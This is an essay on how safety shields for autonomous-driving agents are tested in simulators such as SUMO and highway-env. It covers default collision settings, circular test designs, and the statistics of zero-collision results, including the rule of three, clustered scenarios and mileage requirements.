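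The settings for detecting a crash matter as much as those for preventing one. SUMO's *Safety* page gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that counts as a collision | Below the minimum gap, 2.5 m | Counts some near misses as crashes |
| Check for overlaps inside junctions | Off | Misses crashes between crossing cars |
| Action after a collision | Move the rear car to the next stretch of its route | Removes the wreck and lets both cars carry on |
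| Time between driver decisions | One simulation step, 1 s | Acts as the shortest reaction time |

The collision gap usually adds to the tested agent's collision count. SUMO records a collision when a car stops safely 2 m behind another, unless the experimenter changes the threshold so that only bumper contact counts. Setting a negative value makes SUMO use the car-following model's threshold instead, so papers that name only the simulator leave the threshold unclear.

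SUMO's junction collision check matters in tests where cars cross each other's paths. With the check off, two cars can drive through one another in the middle of a junction without adding to SUMO's collision total, which favours the agent. Even with it on, SUMO never registers collisions at junctions of the type "unregulated". A researcher can detect these missed collisions by measuring the distance between cars independently.

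Moving the rear car after a crash can distort other results. If the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead, SUMO moves the ego vehicle further along its route. An experimenter who doesn't end the episode at the crash could then record both a crash and a completed drive for the same trip. If another car hits the ego vehicle from behind, SUMO moves that car out of the scene and the ego vehicle drives on.

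Shortening the simulation step also makes the other drivers react faster. With steps of 0.1 seconds, they update their speed ten times a second, which gives them very low effective reaction times, according to SUMO's documentation. Researchers can set a longer interval between decisions, but it isn't the default.

### How hard the car behind can brake

SUMO's documentation is inconsistent about the default emergency braking limit for cars, a setting that can determine whether a shielded car is hit from behind. The *Car-Following-Models* page lists a normal braking limit of 4.5 m/s² and an emergency limit of 9 m/s², while the *Safety* page gives the same value for both.

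Suppose the ego vehicle and a follower both travel at 20 m/s, and the follower keeps the smallest gap the Krauss rule allows, 22.5 m including the reserve. The experimenter has turned off the checks on the ego vehicle, and its shield starts a fail-safe manoeuvre, braking at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle stops in 25 m, so the follower has 47.5 m in which to stop. The follower travels 20 m before it reacts. If it can then brake at 9 m/s², it stops after another 22.2 m, about 5 m short of the ego vehicle. If it can brake at only 4.5 m/s², it hits the ego vehicle at about 44 km/h.

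The following car obeyed its rule in both cases. It calculated its safe gap assuming that the car ahead would brake at no more than 4.5 m/s², but the shield braked harder than that. Other SUMO drivers take a car's braking ability from its settings, so a researcher whose agent can brake at 8 m/s² should enter that figure for the ego vehicle. Otherwise the test will include rear-end crashes caused by the wrong setting, and a rule that counts only at-fault crashes will probably exclude them along with the genuine ones.

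### The defaults in highway-env

The other cars in highway-env use the IDM for speed and MOBIL for lane changes. By default, MOBIL's threshold is 0.2 m/s² and its politeness factor is 0, so the drivers ignore what others gain or lose from a lane change. However, they won't change lanes if the new follower would have to brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$, which is 2 m/s² by default. The package also caps the cars' braking at 6 m/s², even when the IDM formula gives a higher value.

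The standard motorway task in highway-env has four lanes and 50 other cars. Its density setting is 1 by default, and researchers can raise it to pack the cars closer together. The other cars all start ahead of the ego vehicle, so if the shield brakes hard in the first few seconds, no car can hit the ego vehicle from behind unless it has already overtaken one.

By default, highway-env runs at 15 simulation steps per second, but the agent chooses an action only once per second. If the ego vehicle is closing on another car at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 m between decisions. A shield that checks only those decisions has to look at least a second ahead, while one that also checks each simulation step can intervene sooner. The decision rate can therefore change the collision count for the same agent and shield. Because all these values are easy to change, "tested in highway-env" is a very vague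 description of a test.

### When the simulator enforces the shield's assumptions

The Krauss rule closely resembles the safe-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, except that their formula also allows for the rear car speeding up before it reacts. A shield that enforces such a distance therefore holds the ego vehicle to the same kind of rule that SUMO already applies to every other car.

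This can make a test circular. For example, the motorway shield of Krasowski and colleagues assumes that no car brakes harder than 11.5 m/s². By default, SUMO's cars brake at 9 m/s² at most and highway-env's at 6 m/s², so no number of episodes will contain a car that breaks the assumption. Even the 10 m/s² emergency stop in the first section's example cannot happen in default traffic from either simulator.

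If the scripted drivers also keep to the shield's other limits, even a million episodes test only the implementation, not whether real drivers keep to the shield's assumptions. Testing the implementation is still worthwhile, as SUMO's own history illustrates. Early versions of SUMO used the square-root formula for safe speed given above. According to Erdmann and Wagner, the formula did not match how SUMO moved the cars from one step to the next, and could lead to collisions. The problem was hidden at first because SUMO did not limit braking in dangerous situations. When later versions enforced the braking limit that the formula assumed, cars began to collide, and the developers had to rewrite the calculation.

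In SUMO, giving the rear car better brakes than the front car could also cause a crash. For example, suppose the front car brakes at 3 m/s² and the rear car at 6 m/s². The rear car would come to rest behind the front car, so the formula allowed it to follow closely, but it passed through the front car before stopping. SUMO now avoids this by treating the front car as if it brakes as hard as the rear car. Rounding also caused collisions, when a final gap came out at about a millionth of a metre below zero. A shield's code could contain any of these errors, and scripted traffic is an easy way to look for them.

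Such a test also shows how much the shield hinders the agent. The proof does not establish how often the ego vehicle will reach its goal, how long it will take, or how often the shield will overrule the agent, so all of these are worth measuring in well-behaved traffic. Running the agent without the shield is also useful, because frequent crashes would show that the episodes contain dangers the shield had to handle.

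To test the assumptions, an experimenter has to let the scripted drivers break them, which SUMO allows in several ways. A model of perception errors makes drivers misjudge the gap to the car ahead and its speed. Drivers can also underestimate how hard other cars brake, ignore, with a chosen probability, a car that has right of way, or drive on after the light turns red. Setting "lcAssertive" to 2 halves the gap a driver requires before changing lanes.

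These settings remove the circularity, but nobody knows how often to use them. Erdmann and Wagner point out that researchers can observe how drivers react but not how they came to misjudge a situation, so there is almost no data to check the perception model against. A crash rate from such a test would depend largely on the error rate the experimenter chose. The test can show which mistakes by other drivers the shield tolerates, but not how often the shield will encounter them. Later sections cover two other ways to vary the traffic: drivers learned from recordings and drivers chosen to cause a crash.

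### Zero collisions at simulated junctions

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, report one of the cleanest zero-collision results and one of the most circular. Their ego vehicle must turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding a car, a pedestrian or both. The other car follows the IDM, yields to the pedestrian and gives way when turning left. At each step, the simulation randomly adds −1, 0 or +1 m/s² to that car's acceleration.

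The team computed the shield from this same traffic model. They divided positions and speeds into a grid, with cells of 2 m and 2 m/s for cars, and calculated, for every cell and action, the highest probability of completing the turn without a collision. The shield allows an action only if that probability exceeds 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the ego vehicle takes the safest one, except in the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, where it brakes hard.

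The team then ran 10,000 simulations. The table gives the collision rate and, in brackets, the average number of time steps to reach the goal.

| Ego vehicle's driver | Pedestrian | Car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0.00% (77) | 0.00% (76) | 0.00% (87) |
| Learned agent with shield | 0.00% (17) | 0.00% (22) | 0.00% (28) |
| Learned agent without shield | 0.63% (23) | 0.20% (15) | 0.96% (22) |
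| Hand-written rules without shield | 0.05% (42) | 2.18% (27) | 3.62% (42) |

The first row is the most informative because a driver that picks at random has learned nothing, so its clean record must come from the shield. The bottom two rows show that the junction was dangerous enough to cause crashes. The hand-written rules are similar to those of the simulated car, so a scripted driver in the ego vehicle's place would crash in up to one turn in 28.

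The zero-collision results, however, are little evidence of how the shield would perform at junctions with other kinds of traffic. The shield was given the other car's rule for choosing its acceleration, the size of the random variation and the probability that a new car would appear. It also had information about whether the car would turn or go straight, which real drivers often fail to signal. The test did check whether the grid was fine enough, since the simulated cars moved continuously and the shield had to interpolate between cells.

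Bouton and colleagues write that hard braking is always safe in this scenario. This assumption holds because the only other car comes from the cross street, so no car is behind the ego vehicle when it brakes. The scenario therefore leaves out the rear-end crashes that made up most of the excluded collisions in log replay.

The team qualifies its zero-collision result, noting that the shield permits a small risk and that more simulations might produce collisions. As with other probabilistic shields, the threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole turn could exceed one in 10,000. The random driver is a useful check on this because it made many separate choices. But if the risk over a whole turn were exactly one in 10,000, a test of this size would produce only one collision on average, and quite often none.

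Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a less circular design in SUMO. Their ego vehicle starts from a standstill at a junction without signs, and either waits or sets off at one of three accelerations. The shield predicts each other car's position by assuming it will keep its current speed, then adds a margin around that position that grows with time. They aimed for a margin of six standard deviations of the prediction error. The shield masks any acceleration that would make the ego vehicle's path overlap one of these regions.

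The simulated cars follow the IDM, so they do not keep a constant speed. The test could therefore have exposed a margin that was too narrow, unlike a test in which the shield and simulator share one model. The team trained each agent for 20,000 simulated episodes and recorded no collisions during training. It then collected statistics on distances and braking over 1,000 trials.

Isele and colleagues state that their guarantees are weaker than others in the literature because they assume that other drivers follow a distribution and "are not adversarial". Their traffic satisfies this by design. It was also thin: a new car appeared with a probability of 0.1 per second, or about one every ten seconds. The 20-second limit on each trial began only once the shield had found a safe action, so the wait for a first opening did not count as a failure. (How such limits affect a collision count is the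 subject of a later section.)

Two other measurements make this zero more informative. Isele and colleagues tracked the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other car, which never fell below 4 m during training for the agent trained to keep its distance. That result does not depend on whether SUMO's junction check was on. They also counted the time steps in which other cars were braking, and attributed all of that braking to the ego vehicle. With scripted traffic, a collision-free turn may mean that the agent chose a good gap or that another car braked in time, and a collision count cannot distinguish the two. The agent trained to avoid making other cars brake succeeded, but sometimes pulled out close behind a passing car.

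### A merging shield that did not reach zero

Scripted traffic does not guarantee zero collisions. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in highway-env to join a motorway from a ramp with a 70 m merging zone. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The simulation runs at 10 steps per second, and the agent decides twice per second, double the highway-env default.

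The shield predicts where the ego vehicle would be after five steps, assuming that the other cars keep their speed. If an action would lead to a collision or a failed merge, the shield replaces it, usually with slowing down. It does not check that slowing down is safe or consider everything the other cars could do. It therefore lacks the kind of guarantee described in the first section, and its design does not rule out collisions.

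The team tested each agent in 400 episodes at each of three traffic densities. Two of the unfinished versions of the agent help to show what the shield contributed:

| Agent | "High" density | "Medium" density | "Low" density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a safety constraint, no shield | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The same with shield | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The same with shield and improved learning method | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

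The full system had collisions at every density, at exactly the same rates as the version without a shield, so there is no sign in these tests that the shield prevented crashes. The shield did improve the team's own measure of risky behaviour, which includes predicted collisions and failed merges. In "high" density, the average of this measure fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the share of successful merges rose from 97.2 to 99.0 percent.

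Li and colleagues give the collision rate in medium traffic as 0.05 in one passage and equate it with two collisions in 400 runs. The correct rate is 0.005, as in their results table, since 0.05 would mean 20 collisions. They also report 1.2 collisions at high density. One set of 400 runs cannot contain 1.2 collisions, so this is either an average over several trained agents or a rounded rate multiplied by 400. The differences between the agents in the table are about one to three crashes each.

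The density labels are also doubtful. The team sets the distance between cars to a fixed safety distance plus $\rho$ times the rear car's speed, and calls traffic dense when $\rho$ is above 0.8. But a larger $\rho$ means a larger gap. At 25 m/s, the variable part of the gap is 12.5 m at the "low" end of the scale and 25 m at the "high" end. If the formula is printed correctly, "high"-density traffic was the sparsest, which would help explain why its collision rate was no worse. The team concludes that its method is not sensitive to density, but one or two crashes per condition are too few to show whether it is.

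Li and colleagues compare their result with an earlier merging study in which several automated cars learned together under a safety supervisor and had no collisions. They write that the earlier group could reach zero only by tuning its settings well, and they doubt that such tuning would carry over to new environments. They also argue that their shorter merging zone makes the task harder, and that the two studies differ too much for a fair comparison. The concern about tuning is still serious, because if researchers adjust an agent and its shield until the crashes stop in one simulator, and then report results from that same simulator, the zero partly reflects how much tuning they did.

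### Traffic too light to tell agents apart

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* how much a collision count can depend on traffic density alone. They tested two unshielded agents in SUMO on a 1 km two-lane road. One was trained under a constraint that penalised coming within 2.7 seconds of a collision, and the other was trained only with ordinary rewards, including a large deduction for crashing. The other cars used the IDM and one of SUMO's lane-change models.

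Each agent drove 400 episodes at each density:

| Vehicles per km | Agent with constraint | Agent without constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 1% (4 crashes) |
| 18 | 0.75% (3 crashes) | 2.5% (10 crashes) |

In Xu and colleagues' tests at 10 vehicles per kilometre, the safer agent had no collisions in 400 episodes, and the ordinary agent did just as well. At 18 vehicles per kilometre, the same safer agent crashed three times. Only the traffic changed between the tests. If they had tested only at the lower density, they could have truthfully reported that the safer agent had no collisions.

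The agents also had little reason to change lanes in light traffic. Each made about 80 lane changes in 400 episodes, or one every five episodes, compared with 226 and 164 at the highest density. Although the study was about lane changing, the car probably stayed in its lane in most of the collision-free episodes.

The constrained agent's advantage in the middle row is based on only four crashes, all by the unconstrained agent. If the two agents were equally safe, the chance that all four crashes would be the unconstrained agent's is 1 in 16. The results at 18 vehicles per kilometre also favour the constrained agent, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

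The crashes also suggest how SUMO was configured. Xu and colleagues describe one in which the unconstrained agent approached the car ahead at constant speed, could not change lanes because another car was alongside, and ran into it. SUMO's default speed check is designed to prevent such collisions, so the team had probably turned it off for the ego vehicle. When a paper reports no crashes for any agent and does not mention the speed mode, readers cannot tell whether the simulator was braking for the agents.

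## How many scenarios were drawn, and what zero failures can prove

In the lightest traffic that Xu and colleagues simulated, their safer agent drove 400 episodes without a collision. An agent that crashes on average once in every 1,000 episodes would also get through 400 without a collision about two times in three. A test with no collisions can therefore only put an upper limit on the crash rate, and that limit depends on the number of episodes.

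### The highest crash rate that fits a clean record

Suppose that every episode has the same probability $p$ of ending in a collision, and that the outcome of one episode has no bearing on the others. The chance of $n$ episodes without a collision is then $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. Setting it to 5 percent gives the upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

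The shortcut $3/n$ works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true crash rate were above the bound, $n$ scenarios would all pass without a crash less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

| Episodes, all without a collision | Upper bound on the crash rate | One crash in about |
|---|---|---|
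| 30 | 9.5% | 11 episodes |
| 400 | 0.75% | 134 episodes |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 668 episodes |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,339 episodes |

Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small trials. In its example, up to 31 percent of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients are also given a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. Seven patients are enough because hearing loss is so common with cisplatin. Collisions are much rarer, so a driving test needs many more trials.

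For Xu and colleagues' safer agent, the bound is 0.75 percent. The same agent crashed at that rate in the densest traffic, three times in 400 episodes, so its crash-free run in light traffic is weak evidence that light traffic was safer. Bouton and colleagues simulated 10,000 junction turns, which gives a bound of about one crash in 3,300 turns. Their shield's risk threshold for a single decision was one in 10,000, and confirming a rate that low for whole turns would take about 30,000 turns without a crash.

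The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. The shielded agents in the inD junction study made about 1,450 test drives, which gives a bound of 0.2 percent per drive, but they completed only about 400. If the car spent the other drives waiting at the junction, the bound per actual crossing is 0.75 percent.

### Ten collisions without the shield, none with it

The shield built by Kochdumper and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It first computes every state the car could reach within 0.8 seconds using any available action. The team represents these states with polynomial zonotopes, shapes whose formulas relate each action to the states it leads to. Where the reachable region overlaps a place another vehicle could occupy, the shield can compute which actions lead there and exclude them.

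An invented example with acceleration only shows the principle. The ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and accelerates at a constant rate $a$. After 0.8 seconds it has moved $16 + 0.32a$ metres, give or take 0.2 m for disturbances. If the rear of another car could by then be as close as 16 m from where the ego vehicle's front bumper started, the shield requires

$$16 + 0.32a + 0.2 \le 16,$$

so $a$ can be at most −0.625 m/s². If the agent proposes to speed up at 1 m/s², the shield makes the car brake gently at 0.625 m/s² instead. The real shield also handles steering. It collects such constraints for every vehicle and every short interval up to 0.8 seconds, then searches for the closest action that satisfies them all.

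For the driving experiment, the team ran 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of test problems for motion planning. The ego vehicle was a simulated BMW 320i that replanned every 0.4 seconds. The agent had trained without the shield, which used set-based prediction for the other road users. The team also tested a faster version of the shield that merges similar constraints.

| Agent | Collisions | Goal reached | Neither | Average computing time |
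|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 10 | 1,907 | 83 | – |
| With shield | 0 | 1,925 | 75 | 0.043 s |
| With shield, constraints merged | 0 | 1,924 | 76 | 0.035 s |

(The "neither" column is a subtraction, and assumes that no episode counts as both a collision and an arrival.)

Considered alone, the shielded agent had no collisions in 2,000 scenarios, which puts the upper bound on its crash rate at about 0.15 percent, or one crash in 668 scenarios. That bound is less than a third of the 0.5 percent measured without the shield, but it would still be a high rate for a car that would meet thousands of such situations.

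The other way is to compare the two agents scenario by scenario. Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate one scenario that both agents drove, though they don't say outright that both drove the same 2,000. In the illustrated scenario, the unshielded agent changes lanes too early and hits the truck beside it, while the shielded agent changes lanes just in time and reaches its goal.

If all the scenarios were shared, ten of them changed from a crash to no crash, and none changed the other way. Had the shield made no difference, each changed outcome would have been equally likely to favour either agent, like the toss of a coin. The chance that ten tosses all land the same way is

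$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.002.$$

This is a two-sided sign test. It normally requires the result of every scenario, because totals can hide changes that cancel out. Here the totals are enough, since a shielded agent with no crashes cannot have had any new ones. If each agent had driven its own set of scenarios, the p-value would have been almost the same, but a sceptic could suspect that the shielded agent got easier traffic.

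The goal counts are harder to interpret because the totals don't show how many drives reached the goal only with the shield and how many only without it. Overall, the shield raised the number of arrivals by 18. If it added 18 arrivals and prevented none, the p-value is below 0.0001. But if all 93 drives that failed without the shield reached the goal with it, and 75 others failed only with it, the p-value is about 0.2, so the improvement could be luck.

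There is therefore good evidence that the shield prevents crashes in this simulator, but much weaker evidence that the shielded car is safe in absolute terms. The shield is known to have prevented a crash in only ten scenarios. With ten scenarios, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the share of such crashes that the shield would fail to prevent.

### Why 2,000 scenarios are worth less than 2,000 trials

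The formula assumes independent trials, but scenarios cut from recordings are usually not independent. The highD recordings contain 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours, so about 25 vehicles enter the camera's view during the 13.6 seconds that a typical vehicle stays in it. An experimenter could replace each of these vehicles in turn with the agent and get 25 scenarios with largely the same cars, gaps and weather. If nothing dangerous happens in those seconds, the agent will probably pass all 25.

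The scenario that Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate has the label DEU_LocationALower-33_16_T-1, which suggests that it too is one of many numbered pieces from a single location. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for such clusters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of scenarios per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 2,000 scenarios were drawn equally from highD's 60 recordings, each recording would supply about 33. A correlation of 0.1 would make the 2,000 scenarios equivalent to about 470 independent ones and raise the bound from 0.15 to 0.63 percent. With a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to 60, and the bound would be 4.9 percent. The true correlation is probably nearer the low end, but Kochdumper and colleagues don't report it.

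The effective number of trials also depends on where the result is supposed to apply. The 4,829 inD scenarios are a large sample of the traffic at three junctions in Aachen, but they count as only three trials for a claim about other junctions. Even if the team had picked the three at random and the shield had worked without failure at all of them, it could still fail at up to 63 percent of all junctions, at 95 percent confidence.

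Running the same scenarios again also adds little evidence. Kochdumper and colleagues tested two versions of the shield on the same 2,000 scenarios, and neither had a collision. Combining the results as "none in 4,000" would count every scenario twice.

Many scenarios also require little intervention from the shield. In the 2020 highD study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, the original drivers changed lanes in only about one scenario in ten. If that share also held in the 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, about 200 of them involved a lane change, and the bound for those is 1.5 percent. Xu and colleagues counted about 80 lane changes in their 400 light-traffic episodes. Because their agent's job was to change lanes, the more relevant bound is 3.7 percent per lane change.

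A clean run is also weaker evidence if the team tried several versions of the shield and published the best result. A shield with a true crash rate of 0.1 percent has a 14 percent chance of completing 2,000 independent scenarios without a crash. If a team tested ten versions with that same crash rate, each on 2,000 new scenarios, there would be a 77 percent chance that at least one had no crashes, and the team would be tempted to publish that version. Kochdumper and colleagues name the look-ahead time and the replanning interval as the main settings to tune, but don't report how they chose 0.8 and 0.4 seconds. They also don't report how they selected the 2,000 scenarios, or whether the agent had trained on any of them. Readers therefore can't rule out that the shield was tuned to the test, though these omissions aren't evidence that it was.

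### A flaw that shows up once in 10,000 episodes

Real traffic is a mixture of many common situations and a few rare ones. Imagine a shield that works perfectly except in one configuration, say a trailer that comes loose from the car ahead, which occurs in a share $q$ of episodes. If the car crashes in that configuration with probability $c$, its overall crash rate is

$$p = q\,c + (1-q)\times 0 = q\,c.$$

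With $q$ = 1/10,000 and $c$ = 1, the shield fails every single time the configuration comes up. The chance that 2,000 random episodes don't contain it at all is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.82.$$

So the test has about a four-in-five chance of missing a flaw that makes the shield useless in this configuration. With 400 episodes the chance of missing it would be 96 percent, and with 10,000 it would be 37 percent. The experimenter would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. If the car crashed only one in ten times it met this configuration, the same chance of seeing a crash would require about 300,000 episodes.

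A shield could also have several such flaws. If it had fifteen, each in a different configuration that turns up once in 10,000 episodes, the total crash rate would be 0.15 percent. A run of 2,000 episodes would still have a 5 percent chance of recording no crashes, so a crash-free run can rule out about fifteen or more such flaws with 95 percent confidence.

All this assumes that the test draws episodes at random from the traffic the car will meet. If the configuration occurs only in rain and every recording was made on a dry day, $q$ is zero in the test, and more episodes of the same kind will never reveal the flaw.

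### How far a car would have to drive

Engineers can apply the same formula to miles on real roads instead of episodes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used it to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

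That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the failure rate to within 20 percent, and the distance needed for an 80 percent chance of showing that cars which really are 20 percent safer than human drivers are in fact safer:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
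| No failures, so a rate no worse than human drivers' | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The required mileage runs into the billions because deaths are rare, and researchers would have to observe 96 of them to measure the death rate to within 20 percent. Showing a 5 percent improvement instead of a 20 percent one would raise the requirement from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, including simulation.

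They also note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components. At that level, zero failures in n scenarios gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.7/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three, which assumes 95 percent confidence. A paper that reports a bound should therefore also give the confidence level.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has nearly driven that distance. It reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and a September post by Waymo (2026) puts the total at 270 million. These figures come from a complete driving system on public roads, not from a test of a shield, but they illustrate the arithmetic with real data.

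The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and whether Waymo's fleet qualifies depends on which deaths are counted. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them, and that car bumped into an empty Waymo. If this death counts, the zero-failure formula no longer applies, and the distance needed for the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

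A recent report claims that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller, who rejects that conclusion, says this single crash makes up a third of the evidence for it. Without the crash, the ratio would be about 1. A result that one crash can overturn is weak evidence for either side.

Waymo argues that the miles needed depend on how many crashes there are to compare and how large the difference is. Its own comparison counts crashes whoever was at fault, and implies three with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about fifty. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, even though 220 million miles are far too few to detect a 20 percent improvement in deaths. In three cities Waymo had no such crashes at all, and its page lists each as a 100 percent reduction. The last column here gives the probability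 that drivers with the human crash rate would also have had none:

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 29% |

Zero serious crashes in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers there. The same result in Atlanta is hardly evidence at all, because human drivers would often have had zero too.

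In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider simple mileage testing impractical even in simulation, where miles are cheaper, because meaningful results would take billions of miles. They propose two tests instead. One resembles a driving test, with set tasks at several levels of risk. The other makes dangerous events more frequent in simulated traffic, then corrects the crash rate for the increase. This technique is called importance sampling, and a later section covers it.

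Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90 percent of crashes involving driverless cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, the loose trailer may be a misleading example, because the configurations in which an agent fails could look ordinary and be hard to find by imagining emergencies.

### When a proof covers the cases nobody sampled

Where the conditions of a shield's safety proof hold, the number of scenarios tested doesn't matter. If the proof covers every cut-in within certain limits, it covers even one that occurs once in 10,000 episodes and never came up in the test. Testing alone could never provide that assurance. For Kochdumper and colleagues' shield, the usual conditions on traffic, sensors and the car's own motion must hold, the software must be free of errors, and the shield must find a safe action in time. Even then, the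 proof covers only the next 0.8 seconds.

The last condition is the most restrictive. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so an action that is safe for 0.8 seconds can leave it with no safe action afterwards. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that their basic shield guarantees safety only up to this 0.8-second horizon. They suggest extending the guarantee indefinitely by adding a planner that takes over with a fail-safe manoeuvre, or by making every plan end in a safe stop. They mention neither addition when describing the driving experiment.

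The illustrated scenario runs for at least 9.2 seconds, many times the horizon, so the proof alone doesn't imply that the car would complete it without a collision. The zero-collision result is therefore more informative than one from a circular test, because it is evidence that the shield rarely, if ever, ran out of safe actions with serious consequences. But the evidence about whole scenarios still comes from a sample, so the 0.15 percent bound and the doubts about independence apply to it.

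A shield with a complete proof, including a fail-safe manoeuvre and a safe start, is in a stronger position. It can cause a collision only if some condition fails, so for the collisions that the proof is meant to exclude,

$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{at least one condition fails}).$$

Researchers still have to estimate the right-hand side from data, but only part of that requires driving the shielded car. For the conditions on other traffic, recordings of human drivers are enough. For example, if none of the 110,000 vehicles in highD braked harder than a shield assumes, the rule of three would put the share of vehicles that do so in such traffic below about one in 37,000. This bound is much tighter than 2,000 test scenarios can give, and it would apply to any shield with the same braking limit. However, the vehicles were recorded at six sites in good weather, and the other conditions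 need separate data.

Kochdumper and colleagues did something similar for the conditions on the ego vehicle itself, using a real model racing car half a metre long. They recorded its motion and chose the sets of disturbances and measurement errors so that their vehicle model covered everything they recorded. In the test they show, the car hit an obstacle without the shield and drove around it with the shield on. The proof covers any other run in which the disturbances and errors stay within those sets, but how often they exceed the sets depends on how much driving the team recorded.

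## How long each test lasts and how far the shield looks ahead

A test of a shielded car involves three lengths of time. The test horizon is how long one episode lasts. The look-ahead is how far into the future the shield checks each action. The third is the period for which the designers claim the car is safe.

In the 2020 highway study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, episodes lasted about 12.5 seconds. The shield checked up to 2.7 seconds of driving plus a full stop, but the safety claim has no time limit, because a cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over when no other action passes the check. Kochdumper and colleagues used a shield that looked 0.8 seconds ahead, and they claimed safety for the same period. They don't give the length of their test scenarios, though the one they illustrate runs for at least 9.2 seconds.

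### Thirty seconds without a crash

In highway-env's standard motorway task, an episode lasts 40 seconds by default, with one decision per second, according to Farama's *Highway* documentation. To save computing time, Farama's source code also defines a variant with fewer cars and 30-second episodes. In both, an episode ends at a crash or at the time limit.

Most studies of language models as drivers use 30-second tests. *DiLu* (2023), which used GPT-3.5, counted a drive as successful if the car kept a reasonable speed for 30 seconds without colliding. *AgentsCoDriver* (2024) adopted the rule of 30 collision-free decisions for groups of cars. *SMARLA* (2023), which monitors reinforcement learning agents, also stops motorway episodes after 30 steps.

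The rule has remained in use through several generations of models. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6-Astra as an unshielded driver and still required 30 decisions without a collision. The car averaged about 11 m/s, so a successful run covers about 330 m. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) uses only 20 decisions per run and ten runs per reported result, for a total of 200 seconds of driving. It presents these runs as tests of how its mechanism works and does not claim that its driver is safer than others.

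### A crash two seconds after the cut-off

Suppose a 12.5-second recording ends with the ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 44 m behind a stationary queue, with cars in the lanes on both sides. At its maximum braking rate of 8 m/s², it needs 56.25 m to stop. If it brakes fully from the last frame onwards, two seconds later it has covered

$$30 \times 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 \times 2^2 = 44 \text{ m}$$

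and hits the queue at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The crash became unavoidable when the gap fell below 56.25 m, about 0.4 seconds before the recording ended. The experimenter nevertheless records an episode without a collision. If the goal happens to be that patch of road, the episode even counts as a completed drive.

In this example, the impact comes 2.4 seconds after the crash becomes unavoidable. If such mistakes are equally likely at any moment during a test, the share of the resulting crashes that happen after the test ends is 2.4 seconds divided by the test's length. That is 60 percent for a four-second test, 19 percent for 12.5 seconds and 6 percent for 40 seconds.

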